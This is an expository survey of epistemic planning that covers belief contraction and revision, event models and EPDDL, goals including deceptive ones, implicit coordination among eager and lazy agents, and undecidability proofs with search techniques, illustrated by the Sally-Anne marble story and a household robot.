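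Suppose there were such an update. It would create copies of the two worlds, each made with some event. Take any copy of the open-door world, and call its event f. If Alice is undecided, some copy of the closed-door world must be at least as plausible as this one, and another copy of the open-door world must be at least as plausible as that closed-door copy. Since the open-door world was less plausible before the update, the event of its second copy must be strictly more plausible than f. The same argument then applies to the new event, and so on without end. This is impossible, because a plausibility ranking always has a most plausible member.

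With rankings, every agent must also be right about her own beliefs. Belardinelli and Zhang give the example of an employer who says he believes in gender equality but consistently favours one group in hiring. One could say he believes that group is better qualified but wrongly thinks he doesn't.

### Adding possibilities back

Belardinelli and Zhang's own repair keeps ordinary epistemic states and adds arrows to them. This is contraction, the loss of a belief without the gain of its opposite. When someone announces that φ might be false, each agent who believed φ starts to consider every world where φ is false, and nothing changes for the others. Writing R_i(w) for the set of worlds that i considers possible at w, the new set is:

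- R_i(w) ∪ {v : φ is false at v}, if B_i φ is true at w
- R_i(w), otherwise

If r tells Sally that the marble might not be in the basket, she gains an arrow from the actual world to itself and keeps the one to the basket world, so she is now undecided. If r then tells her that the marble is in the box, the ordinary product update removes the basket world and leaves her with a true belief. Together, the two steps repair the failure in this story, but Belardinelli and Zhang leave the general properties of such two-step revisions to later work.

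They prove that when φ is a plain fact, contraction makes the agent stop believing φ, provided that the model contains a world where φ is false. She gains no new beliefs about facts, and her beliefs remain consistent if they were consistent before. Sentences about belief are more complicated. If Bob tells Alice that she might falsely believe her door is closed, she becomes undecided about whether it is. She then no longer has the false belief, so what Bob suggested is no longer true.

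Contraction can also make people forget too much. If Alice believes that her door is closed and that there is a department meeting in the afternoon, hearing that the door might be open makes her consider every open-door world, including those with no meeting. She then stops believing there is a meeting, even though she heard nothing about it. Belardinelli and Zhang prove that in a case like this, where a colleague is unsure about both questions, contraction gives the wrong result whichever formula is used.

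They therefore add a second set of arrows to event models, for possibilities that an event introduces regardless of what the agent believed before. This handles the meeting, and also remarks that only some people hear. But after these generalised updates, the arrows may no longer meet the conditions that give agents insight into their own beliefs. An agent who knew exactly what she believed may then become unsure of it, and it is not yet known which event models avoid this problem.

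### Revising one agent's beliefs

Belief revision goes directly from the old belief to the new one. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson proposed conditions, known as the AGM postulates, for how a rational agent should do this. The agent should end up believing the new information. Her beliefs should be consistent if the information is. If the information is compatible with what she already believed, she should keep her old beliefs, add it and draw the consequences.

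In *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)*, Thielscher and Son (2026) adapt these postulates to a single epistemic state with several agents, which is what planners use. They also adapt postulates for repeated revision, one of which requires that if Sally hears one thing and then its opposite, she ends up with the same beliefs as if she had heard only the second.

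They study three ways of revising. The first adds the new belief if it is compatible with the old ones. Otherwise, it discards the whole state and starts again from one in which nobody believes anything about the facts beyond what logic guarantees. This satisfies all the adapted AGM postulates but would evidently be useless to a robot, because correcting Sally's belief would also erase Anne's belief that the marble is in the box, even though Anne put it there herself.

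The second operator uses an event model. If the new information contradicts what Sally believes, the operator changes the worlds she considers possible only as much as needed to make the information true, so her basket world becomes a box world. Other agents' beliefs about the facts don't change. This operator also satisfies the AGM postulates, but it satisfies most of the postulates for repeated revision only under extra conditions.

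The third operator changes every world the agent considers possible, even when the new information is compatible with her beliefs. Thielscher and Son state that it satisfies every postulate, but an example appears to contradict this. Suppose h thinks that either the glasses are in box 1 and the lamp is on, or they are in box 2 and the lamp is off. If she learns that the glasses are in box 1, she should conclude that the lamp is on. But the operator moves the glasses to box 1 in the second world and leaves the lamp off there, so she is still unsure whether the lamp is on.

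The postulates cover only agents' beliefs about facts, and Thielscher and Son leave nested beliefs to future work. This is a large gap for epistemic planning, because the postulates allow an agent to be wrong about her own beliefs. In both of Thielscher and Son's event-based operators, Sally's arrow out of the changed world leads back to the old one. In the marble example, this gives B_Sally(the marble is in the box) together with B_Sally B_Sally(the marble is in the basket), so Sally correctly believes that the marble is in the box but also believes that she still believes it is in the basket.

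A plausibility ranking is enough for a robot that only states definite facts, if someone can supply the ranking, but a robot that says something "might be" true needs contraction or a similar operation.

### Leaving the event model to a program

Writing event models by hand is laborious, and Bolander shows that it is also error-prone. In his first version of the story, the event model for Anne's move has Sally's arrow leading to the null event, so the action itself is defined as one that Sally does not see. If the story is shortened so that Sally never leaves the room, Anne's action is the same and the modeller uses the same event model. The program then concludes that Sally has a false belief about something that happened in front of her.

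Bolander solves this by putting conditions on the arrows, so that one description works for both stories. Sally's arrow from the move leads back to the move if she is in the room and to the null event if she is not.

The size of event models is another problem. In *Representing and Reasoning with Event Models for Epistemic Planning*, Rajaratnam and Thielscher consider three agents in a room with a coin in a box. An agent can open the box, peek inside, attract or distract another agent's attention, or announce that the coin shows tails. When one agent peeks, the coin may show heads or tails, and each of the other two may or may not be looking. One agent's peek therefore needs eight events, and the whole example needs 45. With ten agents, a single peek would need 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

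Rajaratnam and Thielscher's language replaces all this with rules of the form "a causes x if y", where x is either a change in the facts or an observation by a particular agent. A peek causes the peeking agent to observe tails if the coin shows tails, and causes anyone who is looking to observe that the peek took place. A program then generates the events, and an agent cannot tell two events apart if they give her the same observations. Rajaratnam and Thielscher prove that rules of this form can describe any event model in their setting. But the setting covers only knowledge, so an agent who misses an event becomes unsure what happened and never forms a false belief. The language can therefore describe a Sally who suspects something, but not the Sally of the standard story, who has a false belief.

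The coin example comes from earlier work by Chitta Baral, Gregory Gelfond, Enrico Pontelli and Tran Cao Son, which led to the action language mA*. In mA*, the modeller describes what an action does separately from who notices it. An action can change a fact, reveal whether a fact is true, or announce something. The modeller also states the conditions under which an agent observes the action fully or is only aware that it is taking place. All other agents are oblivious to the action. The language's rules then turn the description into an event model.

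EPDDL builds on the same separation. Its syntax follows PDDL, the standard input language for classical planners, which divides a problem into a domain containing the general rules and a problem file containing the particular objects, starting state and goal. Burigana and Fabiano add a third part, the action type library. An action type is a reusable pattern of events and arrows that refers to observability types, such as Fully and Oblivious, instead of particular agents. For example, the type `private` has one event for what happens and a null event. Fully observant agents have an arrow from each event back to itself, while oblivious agents' arrows all lead to the null event.

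The domain then fills in the pattern, as in this version of Anne's move. The event `e-move`, defined elsewhere in the domain, moves the marble from `?x` to `?y`, and `nil` is the null event. Words that begin with a question mark are variables, and anything after a semicolon is a comment.

```
(:action move-marble
  ; any agent ?i can move the marble between two different places
  :parameters (?i - agent ?x ?y - container | (/= ?x ?y))
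  ; use the private pattern with these two events
  :action-type (private (e-move ?x ?y) (nil))
  :observability-conditions (:and
    (?i Fully)                             ; whoever moves it sees the move
    (:forall (?j - agent | (/= ?i ?j))     ; for everyone else:
      (?j if (in-room ?j) Fully            ;   in the room, they see it
          else Oblivious))))               ;   outside, they miss it
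```

This solves Bolander's problem, because the modeller can use the same action description whether or not Sally is in the room. If she is out, the action gives her a false belief. If she stays, she is fully observant and sees the move. Each agent must have exactly one observability type in any given state, so an if-condition needs an "else" unless the modeller has set a default.

A file also lists the features it requires, such as actions that change facts or agents who miss events, so a planner can check whether it supports them. Without such a list, a file can use only public announcements. EPDDL uses the standard product update, so it doesn't fix the failure with false beliefs. If Sally believes something false and then hears the truth, she still ends up believing everything.

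The three observability types in the mixed pattern do not cover every story. Suppose Sally secretly watches through the window as Anne moves the marble. If the modeller makes both fully observant, Anne believes in the model that Sally saw the move, when she should believe that Sally missed it. The story needs a new action type with three events: a move that Sally watches, a move that she misses, and the null event. Only the watched move is designated. At the watched move, Sally has a loop and Anne's arrow leads to the missed move. At the missed move, Anne has a loop and Sally's arrow leads to the null event. Both have loops at the null event. One world times three events gives the three worlds m₀, m₁ and m₂ of the earlier model, with the same arrows.

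## Stating the goal and what counts as a plan

To turn an epistemic state and a list of actions into a planning problem, someone has to add a goal. Bolander (2020), in *Epistemic Planning: Semantic Approach*, defines an epistemic planning task as a triple (s₀, A, G):

- s₀ is the initial epistemic state.
- A is a finite set of actions, each with its event model.
- G is the goal formula, which can mention facts, knowledge and common knowledge.

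A solution is a sequence of actions a₁, …, aₙ in which each action is applicable in the state that the earlier ones produce, and G is true in the last state, s₀ ⊗ a₁ ⊗ … ⊗ aₙ. This is the classical definition with the product update in place of the transition function. But G must be true at every designated world, so the plan must work whichever of them is the actual one, which planning researchers call a strong solution. A weak solution only has a chance of working. For Bolander's father, who doesn't know which post office has the parcel, a weak solution is to try the first office, go home, and wrap the present if he has it.

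### What a goal can ask for

In the glasses task, r wants h to know where her glasses are. The correct formula for this goal is K_h(box1) ∨ K_h(box2). K_h(box1) would be too strong, because no plan can make h know that the glasses are in box 1 if they are in box 2. K_h(box1 ∨ box2) is already true at the start, so the empty plan would achieve it. The table abbreviates the correct formula as k, and the letter c stands for a colleague.

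| Goal | Formula |
|---|---|
| h knows where the glasses are | k |
| h knows whether they are in box 1 | K_h(box1) ∨ K_h(¬box1) |
| r or h knows where they are | K_r(box1) ∨ K_r(box2) ∨ k |
| h knows where they are and c does not | k ∧ ¬K_c(box1) ∧ ¬K_c(box2) |
| r and h both know that h knows | K_r(k) ∧ K_h(k) |
| It is common knowledge that h knows | C(k) |

If there are only two boxes, knowing whether the glasses are in box 1 is the same as knowing where they are. If there are three, a robot whose goal is only for h to know whether they are in box 1 could tell h "not in box 1" and stop, even though h still wouldn't know where they are. A goal can also require that at least one agent knows something, without specifying which, and this makes sense when that agent can tell the others. In an example from *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* (2019), a group of agents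 looks after some machines, and the goal is for at least one agent to know that none is malfunctioning.

Adding a requirement of secrecy to the goal can change the plan. In Bolander's example of a father wrapping a present, anyone in the same place as the father sees him wrap it. If the present must stay secret from his daughter and she is at home, he has to wrap it at the post office.

In the Russian cards problem, Alice and Bob hold three cards each from a pack numbered 0 to 6, and Eve holds the last one. Alice and Bob must publicly tell each other their hands without Eve learning who holds any card but her own. In *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination*, Engesser, Bolander and colleagues (2017) gave this problem to a planner from Alice's point of view. The initial state had 140 worlds, one for each deal. They required Alice to begin by naming five possible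 hands, including her own, and Bob to reply by naming Eve's card. This left 46,376 possible announcements for Alice. After about two hours, the planner found a solution for the case where Alice holds 0, 1 and 2, in which she announces that her hand is 012, 034, 156, 236 or 245.

Suppose Bob holds 3, 4 and 5. Each of the four false hands contains at least one of his cards, so he knows that Alice has 012. Eve holds 6 and can rule out only 156 and 236. Every card from 0 to 5 appears in at least one of the three remaining hands and is missing from at least one, so she cannot tell whether Alice or Bob holds it.

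### Messages that may not arrive

Of the last two goals in the table, "everyone knows" can be achievable when common knowledge is not. The standard example is the coordinated attack problem. Two generals, a and b, win only if they attack at the same time, and they can communicate only by a messenger who may get lost on the way. Let d mean "a will attack at dawn". General a knows d and b does not, so Bolander starts with two worlds. d is true in the actual world, w₁, and false in w₂, and b cannot tell the two apart.

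Sending the messenger has two events. In e₁, which requires d to be true and the messenger to be with a, he reaches b. In e₂, which can happen in any world, he gets lost. General b can tell these events apart, but a cannot. The product update keeps three pairs:

| World | Is d true? | Where is the messenger? |
|---|---|---|
| (w₁, e₁) | Yes | With b |
| (w₁, e₂) | Yes | Lost |
| (w₂, e₂) | No | Lost |

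General a has arrows between the first two worlds, because a does not know whether the message arrived. General b has arrows between the last two, because b receives no message in either. In the actual world, (w₁, e₁), b now knows d, but a does not know that b knows. If b sends the messenger back to confirm, a learns that b knows d, but b cannot be sure that the confirmation arrived.

Write E φ for "everyone knows φ", E² φ for "everyone knows that everyone knows φ", and so on.

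| Messages delivered | Worlds | True in the actual world | Still false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | K_a(d) | E d |
| 1 | 3 | E d | E² d |
| 2 | 4 | E² d | E³ d |
| n | n + 2 | Eⁿ d | Eⁿ⁺¹ d |

The worlds form a chain, with the actual world at one end and a world where d is false at the other. Since the messenger can get lost in any world, each update keeps the whole old chain, paired with e₂, and attaches one new world at the front. A world where d is false therefore stays reachable from the actual world after any number of messages. C(d) requires d to be true in every world that the arrows reach, so no solution exists for that goal, although n messages are enough to achieve Eⁿ d.

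Even the solution for Eⁿ d depends on the point of view. It works for an outside observer who knows that every message will arrive, but general a must allow for a lost messenger and so cannot guarantee even E d.

A robot has the same problem if it sends h a text message and cannot tell whether she has read it. If it tells her face to face, one public announcement is enough for common knowledge. Whether a goal is reachable can therefore depend on the available means of communication, so a modeller who sets common knowledge as a goal should include a public form of communication.

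Bolander and colleagues nevertheless require every goal in their glasses planner to be common knowledge, so their goal is C(k). The agents have not agreed on a plan, so each must be able to tell when to stop. If the goal were only k, a colleague could tell h where her glasses were while r was out of earshot, and r would keep searching after the goal had been reached. An agent who knows that k holds can announce it, and then everyone can stop.

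### Sequences, branches and policies

The father can use a fixed sequence of actions. He goes to the first post office and tries to collect the parcel, does the same at the second, then goes home and wraps it. This takes six steps, although four would be enough if the parcel were at the first office. The robot cannot solve the glasses task with any fixed sequence of its own actions, because until it has looked, it has to plan for both boxes, and each of its two possible announcements would be false in one case.

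A plan with branches solves this:

1. Look into box 1.
2. If K_r(box1), tell h that the glasses are in box 1. Otherwise, tell her that they are in box 2.

The condition has to be about what r knows. If a plan could branch on box1 itself, r could announce the right box without looking. Such a plan would be formally correct, but r could not carry it out.

A policy, which assigns actions to situations, does the same job without if-conditions. Bolander prefers policies because search algorithms produce them more directly. He imposes two requirements. The agent must know that the chosen action is applicable, and it must choose the same action in any two situations that it cannot tell apart. Here is a policy for r:

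| Situation as r sees it | Action |
|---|---|
| r does not know where the glasses are, and neither does h | Look into box 1 |
| r knows they are in box 1, and h does not know where they are | Tell h they are in box 1 |
| r knows they are in box 2, and h does not know where they are | Tell h they are in box 2 |
| It is common knowledge that h knows where they are | None, the goal is reached |

### Plans that other people can follow

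A central planner could give orders to every agent, and the agents would only have to obey them, without understanding the plan. This is a reasonable approach for a warehouse full of robots. A household robot cannot expect a person to take orders, so if its plan includes an action for her, she has to be able to see for herself that the action makes sense.

Engesser and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which Anne is lending Bob her flat while she is away. She has put the key under the doormat, but Bob does not know this. The goal is for Bob to have the key. Under the definition of a solution given so far, Bob taking the key from under the mat counts as a one-step solution. Anne knows that this would succeed, but Bob doesn't, so she has no reason to expect him to try.

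Engesser and colleagues therefore require that whoever acts next knows that the action is possible and leads to a situation from which the rest of the plan will work. Let ((a))φ mean that action a is applicable and that φ is true after it. If agent i does a and then agent j does b, the plan is implicitly coordinated when this formula is true in the initial state:

K_i((a)) K_j((b)) G

Longer plans add one such pair for each action. To check the formula, a planner shifts to the actor's perspective before each update, computing sⁱ ⊗ a instead of the usual s ⊗ a. Anne's one-step plan fails because Bob considers it possible that there is no key under the mat. If she first calls to tell him where it is, K_Anne((tell)) K_Bob((take)) G is true. She doesn't have to ask Bob to take the key or agree on a plan with him, because he can work out his part from what she told him.

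A plan can pass this test for one agent and not yet for another. In another of their examples, agent 1 has a letter for agent 3 but can only hand it to agent 2. Agent 1 knows that passing it along will work. Agent 2 doesn't know whom the letter is for, but will read the name on the envelope when it arrives. Agent 2 therefore can't commit to a fixed sequence of actions in advance, but can adopt a policy of keeping the letter if it is addressed to agent 2 and passing it on otherwise.

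### Solving the glasses task

In Bolander and colleagues' task, both r and h can look into the boxes, so the shortest solution is for h to look into box 1 herself. Whatever she sees, she then knows where her glasses are, and because r watches her look, it is common knowledge that she knows. This takes one step, while having r look and report back takes two, but it is a poor response to a request for help. The modeller can avoid it by penalizing h's actions more heavily than r's or by letting r plan using only its own actions.

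Suppose r looks into box 1 instead. If it finds the glasses there, it knows that it can announce this and that C(k) will then be true. If they are in box 2, it knows that it can announce that, with the same result. Both branches pass the test, so r can start.

If h wanted the glasses in her hands, the planner would reject a plan in which r looks into box 1, finds them there and expects her to take them out. She still wouldn't know which box they were in, so the action is not applicable from her perspective. The planner therefore inserts an announcement before her step. Alternatively, r could fetch the glasses and hand them over. Bolander's 2020 tutorial has the same choice with a cube. If talking counts as less effort than moving things, the only optimal solution is for the robot to say where the cube is and for the human to pick it up.

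If h looks into box 1 and finds the glasses while r is still on its way there, r updates its state with her action and determines that C(k) is already true. The policy has nothing more for r to do, so r stays silent.

If she also takes the glasses out, they are in neither box, so K_h(box1) and K_h(box2) are both false. Under the goal formula, r has then failed, even though h is holding her glasses. The modeller has to add a third possibility, K_h(the glasses are in h's hands), so that the goal is still reached after she picks them up.

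### Waiting for each other and working against each other

*Collective Counterfactual Planning* (2026) describes implicit coordination as planning on the assumption that another agent will recognise the plan and continue it. But several good plans often exist, and the other agent may be following a different one. In *Better Eager Than Lazy?* (2018), Bolander, Engesser and colleagues studied what happens when each agent computes a policy alone. They assumed that each agent knows its policy would succeed if everyone followed it, and that the policy covers every solvable situation that could come up.

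An agent is lazy if it leaves the work to others whenever a successful policy allows this. In an example from Nebel and Mattmüller (2019, *Dynamic Epistemic Logic*), Sarah knocks, and Jim and John both want to let her in. Jim's policy is that John opens the door, and John's is that Jim does. Either policy would work if both men followed it, but each waits for the other, so Sarah stays outside. This is a deadlock, in which the agents know that something can be done but nobody does it, and the goal is not reached. Bolander and colleagues prove that for some solvable tasks, lazy agents always end in deadlock.

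Eager agents instead act themselves whenever a successful policy allows it. They never deadlock, but they can undo each other's work. Suppose Lisa and Ralph have to move a lever from the middle to either end, which is two notches away. Lisa can only pull left and Ralph can only pull right. She pulls it one notch left, he pulls it back, and they can repeat this forever.

The remedy is for each agent to follow a shortest plan and prefer its own actions only to break ties. After Lisa's first pull, the left end is one notch away and the right end is three, so Ralph lets her finish. Bolander and colleagues call such agents optimally eager. The definition of a shortest plan needs care when agents have different information. If the positions are numbered 1 to 5, with the goals at 1 and 5, Lisa might think the lever is at 3 or 4 while Ralph thinks it is at 2 or 3. In the worst case, Lisa counts three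 pulls to the left end and two to the right, so she waits for Ralph. He counts three to the right and two to the left, so he waits for her. Bolander and colleagues avoid this by counting each action from the view of the agent who performs it. Both directions then count as three pulls, and the tie makes both agents willing to act.

With this way of counting, optimally eager agents never deadlock. If they also start with the same information and observe every action equally well, they always reach the goal.

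When they have different information, there is no such guarantee. Suppose both can see the lever, but Lisa knows only that the left end is a goal, and Ralph knows only that the right end is. Each has just one policy that is sure to work, so a rule for choosing among successful policies can't help, and the two policies conflict. Bolander and colleagues conclude that for any group of two or more agents, however they choose their policies, some solvable task exists in which they can fail. Failure isn't certain, since Lisa and Ralph would still succeed if Lisa happened to pull twice before Ralph reacted.

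Part of the trouble is that these policies depend only on the current state. A person in Ralph's place would probably wonder why Lisa pulled left and infer that she knew of a goal there. Bolander and colleagues leave this kind of inference to future work.

Communication can help too. In the main example, two robots must pass each other in a narrow space, and neither is sure where the other is going. If the first to arrive can announce its arrival, for instance by visibly powering down, they are certain to succeed. One of them has to move out of the way first, and the plan takes seven moves, compared with five if both had known everything.

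The positive results assume that every agent is optimally eager, but a person may not be. In the glasses task as first written, the shortest plan is for h to look for the glasses herself. An optimally eager robot would therefore wait for her to look, while h, having just asked for help, waits for the robot.

### False beliefs as goals

The same notation can describe a plan to mislead someone. In the Sally-Anne story, the goal could be that the marble is in the box and B_Sally(the marble is in the basket). If the actions include Sally leaving and Anne moving the marble, a planner that handles belief will find that Anne should move the marble once Sally has left. Nobody has to say anything untrue for this plan to work. The goal is stronger than keeping a secret, since ¬K_Sally(the marble is in the box) would hold even if Sally were merely unsure.

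Lying needs its own description. *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011), a study of the logic of lying, distinguishes three ways in which an agent a can assert φ:

| Kind of assertion | Precondition |
|---|---|
| Telling the truth | B_a(φ) |
| Lying | B_a(¬φ) |
| Bluffing | ¬B_a(φ) ∧ ¬B_a(¬φ) |

Truth-telling here means sincerity, so agent a can tell the truth and be wrong. The paper also shows that an ordinary public announcement is the wrong model for a lie, because it affects the speaker and listeners in the same way, and the liar ends up believing her own lie. An event model can avoid this by treating speaker and listeners differently. The actual event is the lie. The speaker's arrow loops back to that event, while the listeners' arrows lead to an event in which she is telling the truth.

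Planning research was late to take up trust, lies and deception. *Design of a Solver for Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (2019), which proposed a new planner based on mA*, listed them among the topics still to be formalised.

Many planners cannot produce deceptive plans, usually because of modelling choices made for other reasons. The glasses planner of Bolander and colleagues has three such restrictions. Announcements must be true, so r cannot say "box 2" when the glasses are in box 1. All arrows follow S5, so nobody can believe anything false. Finally, the goal must be common knowledge, which alone would rule out deception. If it were common knowledge that the glasses are in box 1 and that c believes they are in box 2, c would believe both, and her beliefs would be inconsistent.

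A robot restricted to S5 arrows and true announcements could still withhold information from people, as Alice and Bob do from Eve. The S5 restriction also has a drawback, since it keeps a planner from planning to correct Sally's mistake. With suitable actions, a planner that can represent the mistake can plan to correct it, but it can also plan to cause it.

A modeller who wants to help Sally without allowing deception could require in every goal that nobody ends up with a false belief, but this would also rule out harmless plans. When Bolander's father privately phones one post office to ask about the parcel, the clerk at the other office thinks nothing has happened, and so falsely believes that he still doesn't know where the parcel is. The requirement would also miss some deceptive plans, because a goal formula applies only to the final state. A robot could mislead someone for an hour,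 tell her the truth at the end, and still satisfy the requirement.

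## How hard plans are to find, and how planners search for them

A classical planner searches a finite space. With n basic facts there are at most 2ⁿ states, so a planner that records the states it has visited will eventually find a plan or run out of states to try. A planner that works with sets of possible states has far more to search, but the number of sets is still finite.

A finite set of facts can give rise to infinitely many epistemic states, because two worlds can agree on every fact and still differ in what the agents know there. The coordinated attack problem needs only three facts: whether general a will attack, whether the messenger is with a, and whether he is with b. But each message that arrives adds a level of shared knowledge, so a planner can keep reaching new states by sending the messenger back and forth.

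The plan existence problem is to determine whether a given planning task has a solution, which can be possible even when the space of states is infinite. *DEL-based Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Charrier and colleagues, 2020) surveys proven results on this problem. The problem is decidable for a class of tasks if some program gives the correct answer, yes or no, for every task in the class. The coordinated attack problem belongs to a decidable class, even though its series of states is infinite. Bolander and Andersen proved in 2011 that plan existence is undecidable for epistemic planning as a whole.

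### A computer made of worlds

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will eventually halt. Bolander and Andersen translated each Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, into an epistemic planning task that has a solution exactly when the machine halts. A program that could tell whether any given task has a solution could therefore also tell whether any given machine halts, so no such program can exist.

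Bolander and colleagues sketch a tidier version of the proof, which Sébastien Lê Cong, Sophie Pinchinat and François Schwarzentruber published in 2018. It uses a cellular automaton, a row of cells that each hold a symbol. At each step, all the cells update at once, following a rule based on each cell's old symbol and those of its two neighbours. Under Rule 110, for example, a 1 between two 1s becomes 0, while a 1 with a 1 on its left and a 0 on its right stays 1. Some cellular automata can simulate any Turing machine, and the proof uses one of these with 18 symbols.

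The translation into a planning task works as follows:

- Each cell becomes a possible world, and the facts in that world encode the cell's symbol. Five facts are enough for 18 symbols, because they have 2⁵ = 32 combinations.
- Arrows join neighbouring worlds, and the two agents a and b take turns. Agent a cannot tell world 0 from world 1, b cannot tell world 1 from world 2, a cannot tell world 2 from world 3, and so on. A sixth fact, "even", is true in every second world, so that a formula can tell left from right.
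- One action carries out a step of the automaton. Its postconditions set the facts in each world according to the facts in the worlds next to it.
- The same action adds two worlds at each end, so the row never runs out of room.
- The goal formula describes a pattern of symbols that appears only if the machine halts. Two more actions shift the whole row left or right, to bring the pattern to the designated world, where the planner checks the goal.

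The postconditions can depend on what a neighbouring cell contains because evaluating a knowledge formula involves following arrows to other worlds. Suppose the fact "one" means that a cell contains a 1. At world 0, the formula ¬K_a ¬(one ∧ ¬even) means that a considers a world possible where "one" is true and "even" is false. World 1 is the only world a's arrows reach from world 0 where "even" is false, so the formula is true exactly when the cell on the right contains a 1.

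The construction needs only two agents, three actions, six facts and S5 arrows. The actions and the goal are the same for every machine, and only the initial state differs. So planning can be this hard even with few agents and actions, and a household robot's domain could easily be larger.

The theorem rules out a single program that can correctly tell, for every task, whether a plan exists, but planners can still find plans. A planner that tries all sequences of one action, then all sequences of two, and so on will find a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. If none exists, it may search forever.

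### Actions that only inform

The cellular automaton depends on postconditions, which rewrite the symbols. In 2013, Guillaume Aucher and Bolander showed that planning is undecidable even without postconditions, when every action, like looking or talking, changes only what agents know.

An epistemic planning problem can encode a machine with two counters, which the machine can raise, lower and test for zero. Such a machine can imitate any Turing machine. In the epistemic state, each counter is a chain of worlds whose length is the number in the counter, so raising the counter adds a world to the chain. The actions cannot change any facts, but they can change the number of worlds, which is enough to store a number of any size.

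Aucher and Bolander's proof that epistemic planning is undecidable allowed preconditions to nest knowledge to any depth. By 2016, Tristan Charrier, Bastien Maubert and Schwarzentruber had shown that depth two is enough to make the problem undecidable. The problem is decidable if preconditions mention only facts and actions don't change any facts. The only case still unsettled in Bolander and colleagues' 2020 classification was preconditions of depth one, such as K_r(box1).

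In *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (April 2026), Achilleos settled the question by proving that this case is undecidable too. His proof starts from a puzzle devised by the logician Emil Post. Each tile in a set has one string of 0s and 1s on its top half and another on its bottom half. The aim is to lay tiles in a row, using each any number of times, so that the top and bottom read the same. For example, a tile with 0 above 01, followed by one with 10 above 0, gives 010 on both lines. No program can decide, for every set of tiles, whether such a row exists.

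Achilleos turns a set of tiles into a planning task whose plans have two stages. In the first stage, each action lays a tile by lengthening two branches of worlds, one for the top line and one for the bottom line, until a single action ends the stage. In the second stage, each action removes one symbol, either 0 or 1, from the end of both branches. If one branch ends in the other symbol, the state records a failure from which the plan cannot recover. The plan succeeds if it empties both branches, which is possible only if the two lines match.

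The construction is hard to get right because a precondition of depth one can test only worlds one arrow away. No event can compare the two lines as a whole, so the actions have to work from the ends, one symbol at a time.

Achilleos proves the result for two or more agents under any principles of knowledge, including S5. With a single agent, the answer depends on negative introspection, the principle that an agent always knows what it does not know. The standard logics S5 and KD45 both include this principle, which makes the single-agent problem decidable. The agent is always right about its own beliefs, so nested beliefs add no information, and finitely many facts allow only finitely many different states. For agents that follow these logics, the undecidability therefore comes from reasoning about each other.

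### Restrictions that make the problem easier

A modeller can often stay within a decidable class. The table lists the main ones from Bolander and colleagues' survey, with the entry for depth one and no changes to facts updated from Achilleos. All the results are for fixed sequences of actions, not policies.

| Restriction | Decidable? | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Separable actions that change no facts | Yes | NP-complete |
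| Separable actions that may change facts | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| A limit on the length of the plan | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Preconditions mention only facts, and no facts change | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Preconditions and postconditions mention only facts | Yes | Rises steeply with the depth of the goal |
| Preconditions have depth at most 1, and no facts change | No | – |
| Preconditions have depth at most 1, and postconditions mention only facts | No | – |

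NP contains the problems for which a program can check a proposed answer quickly, even if finding one may take very long. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though it may need a very long time. "Complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, so several of these restrictions reduce the worst-case difficulty of epistemic planning to that of classical planning.

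An action is separable if no two of its events can happen in the same world. r's look into box 1 is separable, because one event requires the glasses to be there and the other requires them not to be. A public announcement is separable because it has only one event. In the product update with a separable action, each old world produces at most one new world, so the number of worlds in the state never grows.

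If separable actions also don't change any facts, each one either removes a world or an arrow or has no effect. A shortest plan therefore has no more steps than the total number of worlds and arrows in the initial state. The basic glasses task, whose actions are looks and true announcements, is one of these easy cases.

Anne's unseen move is not separable. Its null event can happen in any world, including the one where she moves the marble, which is how one world became two. The same is true of a glance that a colleague on the phone fails to notice, and of a message that may get lost. Actions that can give someone a false belief about what has happened tend not to be separable, because the model must include one event for what really happened and another for what that person thinks happened, and both must be possible in the same world.

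If preconditions mention only facts and no facts change, the state can grow, but the order of the actions doesn't affect the result. For a goal of depth d, no plan needs to repeat an action of size m more than mᵈ times, so there are only finitely many combinations of actions to consider.

Bolander and colleagues conclude that the problem is hard because it combines states that grow with preconditions that test what agents know. Removing either one makes the problem decidable. If every action has only factual preconditions and postconditions, the problem is decidable, but adding public announcements of depth one is enough to make it undecidable. A household robot would probably need both growing states and knowledge preconditions, because people move things while others are out of the room and the robot should announce only what it knows. So no general guarantee of decidability covers its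 domain, although any particular task may still be easy.

### The basic search

Most epistemic planners build on breadth-first search, which examines all states one action away from the start, then all states two actions away, and so on. The basic version keeps a queue of states to examine:

1. Put the initial state in the queue.
2. Take the first state out of the queue. If the goal formula is true in it, return the actions that led there.
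3. Otherwise, apply every applicable action to the state, using the product update.
4. Shrink each resulting state to the smallest one that makes the same sentences true.
5. Add each shrunken state to the queue unless it has come up before, and return to step 2.

The first plan this search finds is a shortest one, but the search can be slow. If ten actions are applicable in every state and no state repeats, there are a million sequences of six actions. Each product update also takes longer as the state grows, and an action with several events can multiply the number of worlds. Steps 4 and 5 limit both kinds of growth.

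### Shrinking a state

Two epistemic states make exactly the same sentences true if there is a bisimulation between them. A bisimulation pairs worlds of one state with worlds of the other, including the two designated worlds, and has to meet three conditions:

- Paired worlds have the same facts.
- If w and w′ are a pair and agent i has an arrow from w to v, then i also has an arrow from w′ to some v′, where v and v′ are a pair.
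- The same holds in the other direction, from w′ to w.

Worlds within a single state can match each other in this way too, and bisimulation contraction merges each set of matching worlds into one. To find these sets, a planner first groups worlds where the same facts hold. It then splits any group in which some worlds have an arrow for agent i into a certain group and others do not. It repeats this for all agents until no group needs splitting, then merges each group into one world.

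Suppose Sally has left the room, the marble is in the basket, and both women believe so. This state has a single world. Anne moves the marble to the box, which gives the familiar false-belief state with two worlds, m₁ and m₂. Then she changes her mind and moves it back, again unseen. This action has an event for the move, which requires the marble to be in the box, and a null event. The move is possible only in m₁, and the null event is possible in both worlds, so the product update produces three:

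| World | Made from | Marble | Anne's arrow leads to | Sally's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (actual) | m₁ and the move | Basket | x | z |
| y | m₁ and the null event | Box | y | z |
| z | m₂ and the null event | Basket | z | z |

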